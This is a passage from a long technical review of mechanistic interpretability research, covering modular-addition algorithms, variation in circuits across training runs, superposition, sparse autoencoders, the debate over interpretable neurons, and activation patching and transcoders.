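The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies activations by weights it computes from the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the attention weights with constants and trained the network on addition modulo 59. It still learned to answer every question correctly.

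They concluded that it used a different algorithm from the clock described above, which they named the pizza. The pizza algorithm also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points. For 7 and 8 the average is (−0.68, −0.68), a point inside the circle in the direction of 225°. The averages for 0 and 3 and for 4 and 11 lie in the opposite direction, at 45°. All pairs that add up to 3 have averages on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The algorithm gets the answer by finding the line nearest to the average, or the slice of the pizza that the average falls into.

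Since the line for 3 o'clock is at 45° and 3 o'clock itself is at 90°, the network has to double the angle. It can do so using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 7 and 8 this gives

½|cos A + cos B| − ½|sin A + sin B| = 0.68 − 0.68 = 0

and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.97. The result, (0, 0.97), points to 3 o'clock as before, but it is slightly shorter than the clock's (0, 1).

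The shortening is a problem when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs average to the centre, so this algorithm can't tell them apart. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. The network makes up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are closer together on another. With only one circle left, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

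The two algorithms give the same answers but different scores. In the pizza algorithm, the right answer's score shrinks as a and b approach opposite points on the circle, while in the clock algorithm it doesn't depend on the distance between them. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. An outsider might be able to tell the algorithms apart from the scores for every answer, but not from the chosen answers alone.

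Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention a network kept. Networks with little attention tended to use the pizza algorithm, and with more they switched quite sharply to the clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks appeared to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met the team's strict criterion for circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future work.

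### One scheme or two

The universality hypothesis holds that similar networks trained on similar data arrive at similar solutions. If a small change to a network's design instead produces a different algorithm even for addition, an explanation of one network is unlikely to apply to others. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) defend the hypothesis in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* by describing both algorithms as versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, an old method for working with remainders.

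Because 12 = 4 × 3, the method adds 7 and 8 on the 12-hour clock using remainders from division by 4 and by 3. Dividing 7 and 8 by 4 leaves remainders of 3 and 0, which add up to 3, so the answer must also leave 3 when divided by 4. That narrows it down to 3, 7 or 11. Dividing 7 and 8 by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the answer must be divisible by 3. That allows 0, 3, 6 or 9. The answer is 3, the only number on both lists.

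The numbers 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split this way. But a unit tuned to one frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and those numbers form a rough version of such a list. Each frequency rules out some answers, and several together leave only the right one. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in both of Zhong's network designs and in plain networks without attention.

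In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, a clock and a pizza. They analysed all the first-layer units tuned to one frequency as a group. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the inputs formed the same disc of averaged points, so the clock network contained a pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with normal attention and those with constant attention were nearly the same by this measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

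A plain network that received its two inputs side by side, without adding them first, formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count the two shapes as one family, because flattening the doughnut in the right way produces the disc.

This is good evidence for convergence, and it fits the observation in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) that many studies of modular addition have found the numbers arranged in a circle. But whether these networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail we require. Zhong's two example networks differ in how their scores depend on the inputs, even if both begin with a disc. They share an algorithm if we describe it as narrowing down the answer with several frequencies, but they may not if we also include how the later steps turn the disc into scores.

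Researchers disagreed for two years about whether there were two mechanisms or one, even though the networks are tiny and everyone involved could read all the weights and test every input. McCracken and colleagues describe a similar dispute about networks that combine permutations, in which a second team examined networks trained under the same conditions as the first team's and reported a different algorithm.

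### The same answer from one head or five

Language models are harder to compare because nobody has a complete algorithm for even one. He and colleagues therefore asked the simpler question of how many attention heads carry the answer. They used ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 heads. The runs differ only in their random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training.

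One of the tasks is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is Anna. He and colleagues used interchange interventions, with a second prompt in which Anna gives the drink as the donor. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then preferred the donor's answer, Tom, more than 90% of the time. All ten runs were 91 to 99% accurate on the task.

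| Heads in the smallest sufficient set | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

The sharp threshold exaggerates some of these differences but doesn't account for all of them. The best single head succeeded on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

The mechanism also kept changing within a single run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over that period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest sufficient set they found changed 12 times. Across all ten runs and four tasks, they compared 161 pairs of successive snapshots whose accuracy differed by less than two points, and the size of the set changed in 106 of them at one or more of three thresholds.

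Networks that use different numbers of heads may still use the same algorithm. Three heads in one network may do together what a single head does in another, much as some recurrent networks spread a running total over several modes and others keep it in one. The experiment also covers only the heads that output the answer at the last word, not the earlier steps that determine who received the drink.

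Other comparisons gave more uniform results. He and colleagues tested five models with GPT-2 small's design that shared a training recipe and differed only in their seed. In each, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. GPT-2 small itself, which OpenAI trained separately, needed three heads, although all six models were 98.9 to 99.8% accurate. Among 30 small recurrent networks with perfect accuracy on another task, ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. How much the mechanism varies seems to depend a lot on the model and the task. We can't infer from ten runs of one small model what is typical of large ones.

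### Two drawings of a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same output. One evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and gave its colour. Users picked the pictures they liked, and the software produced variations by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding units. One line of descent led to the network in the paper, which draws a skull.

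Such a network is useful for research because its picture shows its output for every possible input, and we can draw the activations of each hidden unit as a picture too. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull, and its skull looks identical to the evolved network's.

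The two networks' hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, the units' pictures are symmetrical from an early layer on, and separate units correspond to the shape of the head, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and only the final output is symmetrical. Changing one weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

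Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network handles a single idea, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing someone's hair also changes the trees behind them. Rotating a layer's coordinates sometimes reveals a hidden variable, so a network that looks disorganized in one set of coordinates might look orderly in another. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of coordinates and also changed the weights in random directions, and the trained network still looked disorganized.

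The comparison isn't quite fair to conventional training, though. The target picture was the evolved network's own output, so we already knew it had a tidy description in that network's terms. The training data also included every pixel, so a network that drew the left and right halves separately would have had no more error than one that used the symmetry. Conventional training may not be the main cause either. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary software produced bloated networks when given a fixed target picture and no human guidance. The design of the network may matter as well. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) compares the evolved networks with others of various depths and densities and, as its title indicates, finds orderly internals only in a narrow range.

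The evidence that large language models have the same problem is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, and they acknowledge they can't tell whether it had learned a single way of counting or just covered more cases. They are also inferring the inside of a model from a handful of its outputs, which their own skull example shows is risky. Studies of model internals provide better support, because they found collections of narrow rules where a general one would do. For example, one rule in a network trained on the board game Othello applied only to a few particular squares.

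### When the difference matters

If a network gives the right answer to every possible input and nobody intends to change it, its mechanism makes no difference to the user. Modular addition is such a case, so the clock and pizza algorithms would serve the user equally well.

However, the mechanism matters to anyone who wants to monitor or modify a network, even if its outputs are perfect. A monitor that tracks the one head carrying the answer in one Pythia run would miss most of what happens in another. It could also go out of date during training without any change in accuracy. The difficulty of checking claims about heads also changed during training. In the run described above, the minimum number of trials set by D* varied 38-fold.

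The mechanism may also affect what a network can learn next. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network with orderly internals can build on them, because small changes to its weights produce sensible variations. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues tried to test this in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) by making a network's internals more regular. They trained a second, smaller network to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and penalized the main network for activations that were hard to reconstruct. Irregular patterns are harder to compress, so the penalty pushes the main network towards regular ones.

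On division with a modulus of 97, a transformer with ordinary weight decay fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to answer unseen questions. With the additional penalty, it needed about a twelfth as many steps, comparing the median runs out of eight. The effect is large, but the penalty may work simply by discouraging memorization, which many other methods also do. The comparison also counts only the main network's training steps and leaves out the computation used to train the second network. It measures how quickly a network learns its original task, whereas Kumar and colleagues' argument is mainly about learning new ones.

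The practical effect is clearest on unfamiliar inputs, as with the BERT copies. A company that picked one of the hundred by its score on the standard test would have been choosing almost at random between a model that used grammar and one that mostly ignored it.

### Scores that miss the difference

Researchers can't inspect every pair of networks unit by unit, so they often compare them with a similarity score. In one common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), they show both networks the same images, measure how far apart each network's internal states are for every pair of images, and then measure how well the two sets of distances agree. Another method, CKA, relies on similar comparisons between inputs.

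These scores can't detect some differences in organization. Suppose one network has a unit for dogs and a unit for cats, so a dog gives the activations (1, 0) and a cat gives (0, 1). In a second network, a dog gives (0.71, 0.71) and a cat gives (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between dog and cat is 1.41 in both networks, so they are identical under RSA. But the second network has no separate unit for each animal. Its first unit is positive for dogs and negative for cats, and its second unit responds equally to both.

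In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) produced such a difference on purpose. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, 20 in the usual way and 20 with an extra term that pushed each unit to specialize in one digit. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate.

| Measure | Usual training | Specialized units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
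| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how the units are organized | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The first three rows give each group's similarity to ordinarily trained networks. RSA and CKA didn't detect the change. The measure in the third row, which Bertram and colleagues recommend, did detect it, as expected, since it compares the units' response patterns, which the extra term altered. The difference on blurred digits is independent evidence that the two kinds of network don't work in quite the same way, but the difference is small.

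Similarity scores can also understate how much networks have in common. For the recurrent networks discussed earlier, a standard score rated different architectures as dissimilar even though their fixed points had nearly the same layout. A score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether two networks share a mechanism. Interventions are a better test, because if two networks use the same mechanism, corresponding changes to their activations should have corresponding effects on their outputs.

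## Inspecting single neurons and learned features

A network would be much easier to explain if people could interpret its parts one at a time, and the obvious parts to try are its units, usually called neurons. If one neuron in an image classifier responded only to wheels and another only to fur, we could label every neuron and then study how they work together. Some neurons come close to this, but others seem impossible to label with a single concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes a description of one that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

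Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Most neurons in language models long seemed to be polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a large version of GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. However, GPT-4 may have missed patterns that a better investigator would have found.

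### Five features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis offers a reason why single neurons are hard to interpret. A layer with 768 numbers has only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are almost at right angles. If each feature is a direction and few features are present at once, a network can store more features than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in many of them.

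Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to do this. They generated lists x of n artificial features. Each feature was absent (zero) with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, b is a list of constants, and column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimized the squared error, with more weight on the features the researchers had declared important.

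With five features and two dimensions, the network kept more features as sparsity increased. When all the features were always present, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon with 72° between neighbours.

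In the pentagon, the network reads a feature by measuring how far the state points in that feature's direction. If feature 1 is present at full strength, its own reading is 1, but its two neighbours each have a reading of cos 72° = 0.31, and the two features further away each have a reading of cos 144° = −0.81. These false readings are called interference. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and adding a constant of −0.31 removes the positive ones.

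| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single feature slightly too weakly, which longer vectors can correct. It happens to recover two neighbouring features perfectly. But when features 1 and 3 are present together, it outputs a value for feature 2, which is absent, and nothing for features 1 and 3. The network can tolerate such mistakes at 90% sparsity because two or more of the five features occur together in only 8% of examples, compared with 81% at 50% sparsity.

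The same thing happened with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 in 20. It never happened without the ReLU, because a linear network does best by keeping the most important features and dropping the rest. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can do simple calculations, such as taking absolute values, on features in superposition. But they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

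We'd expect superposition to produce polysemantic neurons, since all five features affect the first of the pentagon's two numbers. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The two-unit network described earlier, whose first unit was positive for dogs and negative for cats, had polysemantic units even though it had only two features to represent. The same post on polysemanticity lists this kind of rotation as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition.

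### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store its features this way, reading its neurons one by one is the wrong approach, and we first have to recover the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For an internal state h it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec f + b

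Here f gives the strength of each dictionary entry, and the columns of W_dec are the entries' directions, with their lengths fixed at 1. In the classic version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of many entries, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers don't specify in advance what the entries should represent, but label them after training by looking at the texts that activate them.

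The objective has no term for matching the original network's features, so a dictionary with different entries can score better. In the pentagon, features 1 and 2 at full strength add up to a vector of length 1.62. Describing it with both features contributes 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum in the second term, while a single new entry pointing halfway between them contributes only 1.62. If the two features often occur together and the dictionary has room, training may add an entry for the combination. The penalty also shrinks every estimated strength. With λ = 0.2, a lone feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9.

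Sparse autoencoders produced striking early results. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported the finding stated in its title, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed the activity of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time. One feature responded to bugs in several programming languages. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model predicted an error message for code that had no bug.

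These dictionaries were far from complete. About 65% of the entries in the largest one never became active in a big sample of text. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them.

### Testing the dictionaries

A direct test of an autoencoder is to replace a layer's activations with its reconstruction and measure how well the language model then predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers had often reported the damage in a way that made it look small. A rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvements take more computing power as the error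 gets lower. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to convert errors into computing power accurately.

The part of the model's activations that the dictionary leaves out affects the model's output, whatever its exact size. A replacement model built from learned features, which some researchers use to trace the original model's steps, has to include this unexplained remainder.

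Another test is to train the dictionary twice, from different random starting weights. If an autoencoder finds the features that a network uses, both runs should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), trained dictionaries of 131,000 entries on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that runs with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Dictionaries trained with the classic penalty shared more features across runs than those with a newer design. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe the activations usefully, but it is poor evidence that the network has a corresponding part. As with the circuits counted earlier, several different descriptions fit the same network.

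Heap and colleagues (2025) tried the method on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The dictionaries' scores, including automated ratings of how interpretable their entries were, were broadly similar to those for trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares results like this to a brain scan in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper notes that other popular methods, including probes and some causal analyses, can also produce plausible explanations of random networks.

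Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a dictionary learned from a random network can easily contain an entry that responds to one word, and a rater will find that entry easy to interpret. Its score then reflects structure in the text. Dictionaries from trained and random networks may still contain different features, but we can't tell from the usual scores whether training produced them, so researchers should routinely include a random network for comparison.

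In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A probe, here a linear classifier trained directly on the activations, did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts that weren't in its training data. Classifiers that used a small number of dictionary entries did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped that clean features would help. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse than the original probe, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. Training the autoencoder on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and the team made this line of research a lower priority.

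A probe needs labelled examples of the thing it should detect, but people want dictionaries partly to find things that nobody has thought to label. DeepMind's test provides little evidence about how well they do this. Where labels exist, however, dictionaries have a poor record. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites several comparisons in which supervised methods did better.

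### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate features that seemed to be tangled together in a network. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to find some of the original polysemantic neurons, argued that most of this tangling was never there. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata calls superposition "the wrong explanation" for InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first studied the problem.

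Part of the evidence comes from retraining that classifier. In the original, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same, added design changes invented since then to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than combining unrelated things. In larger versions, these categories split into narrower ones, such as particular kinds of car.

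This exposes a limitation of the toy models. Elhage and colleagues generated each feature independently, so their data contained no broader categories that a network with too few neurons for every feature could represent instead. Real images contain many such categories. The retrained classifier shows that a network can be interpretable, but it doesn't establish how other kinds of networks are organized.

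Cammarata also revisits the textbook examples. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread out into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He now thinks the neuron that responded to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

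Neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats these two signs, or poles, separately. From preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many of the apparent extra functions developed from the main one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

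Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is less precise than it sounds. It depends on how many weak activations we count and on what we regard as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could be counted as representing one thing or three. He would rather people treated the number as a rough guide than as a measurement.

### Neurons as a basis

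In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published the measurements behind the essay (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role in the computation, or one role that mattered far more than their others.

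They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they evaluated and tested whether the descriptions could predict anything:

| Task, given only the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick out a passage that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations after removing it | repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write text that activates the neuron | stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens |

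This is much better evidence than a rater's opinion that a label looks sensible. The first task is easy, though, because a rough label such as "American places" would be enough to separate a passage about Colorado from random text, even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. A vague label is less likely to pass the simulation, but the simulation covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

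Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it gains if people believe that networks are readable. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* describes Goodfire's programming interfaces, corporate customers and a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

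Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, a circuit about as small as those made of dictionary features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used an MLP layer's outputs, which mix its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using the outputs.

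Where we measure also helps to reconcile the two camps. A nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which favors features that line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such favored directions, because we could rotate all its coordinates, adjust the weights to match and get the same model. It also has much less room. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons in its 12 layers, and all of them write into the same 768 numbers, so their contributions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. On this view, Elhage and colleagues could be right about the residual stream and Cammarata about the neurons.

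Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on whether we examine its inputs or its outputs. An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both contexts it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description based on its inputs doesn't mention the name. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

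However, neurons have the same practical problem that DeepMind found with dictionaries. In Part 2 of the same work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Objections

The news summary also paraphrases three reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

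Potts made his first complaint before Goodfire published its measurements, which weaken it somewhat. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Someone could know the main function of nine in ten neurons and still understand almost nothing about how a model writes a proof. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

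Other critics have questioned the measurements. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error for each. Within each family of ordinary models, which are not divided into experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse if we include the expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched. The share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule then rises from 7.8% to about 18%.

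The same study suggests that a router can make an expert's neurons look selective, because they receive only the tokens the router has already sorted to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as routing did. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model and is still preparing a test of the 90% figure.

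In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also asks which documents Goodfire used in its tests, and would like to see the same tests on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to break its safety training. This seems to me the most important objection for safety, because people want to look inside a model largely to learn what it will do on inputs that ordinary text doesn't contain, and a neuron's description could fail on those inputs.

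### How the labelled parts act together

Even if Goodfire is right and every neuron gets an accurate label, a reader would face about 286,000 labelled activations for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. Those neurons form about 41 billion pairs, and any pair might interact. Labels wouldn't remove the difficulty we saw in the small XOR network, where we had an exact formula for each of the four units, yet whether the network needed unit 2 depended on whether unit 1 was present.

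Even when the parts of a network are clear, the weights can mislead about how they interact. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Parts of a transformer communicate through the crowded residual stream, so a part that writes in one direction slightly affects every part that reads from a nearby direction. In the pentagon, anything that writes feature 1 has a connection of strength 0.31 to anything that reads feature 2, whether or not the network has a use for it. Some of these accidental connections are large, and some join features that never occur together. Anthropic found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, but a wiring diagram drawn from the weights would include them all.

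The combined effect of several parts can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors that each pushed a language model towards a different behaviour when added to its activations. Adding both vectors together produced an unrelated third behaviour. Another vector produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Hewitt optimized the vectors to do this, so the experiment shows that such effects are possible but not how common they are in normal use.

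Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The neurons' labels make sense, but a reader couldn't tell from the labels alone which of those neurons the model could do without.

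## Tracing causes inside language models

We can label a neuron correctly and still not know whether the model could produce a particular answer without it. To find out, researchers intervene on the model while it runs, much as we did when we replaced the toy network's units one at a time. They combine the results of many interventions to try to work out the steps that lead from a prompt to an answer.

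### Removing and replacing activations

Researchers can replace an activation with zero, an average over a dataset or the value from another input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) calls these zero, mean and interchange ablation.

The choice of replacement value can change the result. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and training has fitted later layers to that range. Setting the activation to 0 may damage the model on every input, even if the small variations carry no information. Setting it to its average, 10, removes only the variations. The dataset used to compute the average also matters. An average over prompts for one task preserves whatever those prompts have in common, while an average over all kinds of text removes more.

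In one example, Cirillo and colleagues used a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They ran it on the sounds of a vacuum cleaner and of rain, then copied the output of the first MLP from the vacuum cleaner run into the rain run. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Copying the output of the second or third MLP instead also changed the answer, so any one of the three is enough, but we can't conclude that the network needs any particular one. The experiment also doesn't show what these layers compute, since an early layer influences almost everything after it.

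Patching takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that covers all components with two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes slopes. If f is a component's activation and M is a measure of the output, then swapping input x for x̃ changes M by about

ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂f) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

The formula is exact only if M depends linearly on f. In the earlier toy network, the output was 3 × max(0, a − b) + (a + b). On the input (1, 3), raising a to 4 raises the output from 4 to 10. But the slope at (1, 3) is only 1, because the first term is switched off there, so the formula gives a rise of 3 instead of 6. The method is useful for choosing which components to patch properly, but it can miss a component that is just below its threshold.

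### Replacing MLPs with readable features

Patching whole layers or attention heads shows where information flows but not what it represents. To explain a computation step by step, researchers need parts they can label and a way to calculate how each part affects the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed the transcoder for this purpose in 2024. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer in which only a few features are active at once. It can therefore stand in for the MLP, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a single internal state.

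At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' activations a and the predicted MLP outputs ŷ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

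JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training brings ŷ close to the MLPs' real outputs and penalizes active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the largest of these cross-layer transcoders had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. For each prompt they study, they therefore build a corrected version that copies the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original model's run and adds an error term wherever the features don't reproduce the original's value. These corrections guarantee that the output on that prompt is exactly the same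 as the original's, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

Once the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. The network of all these contributions is called an attribution graph.

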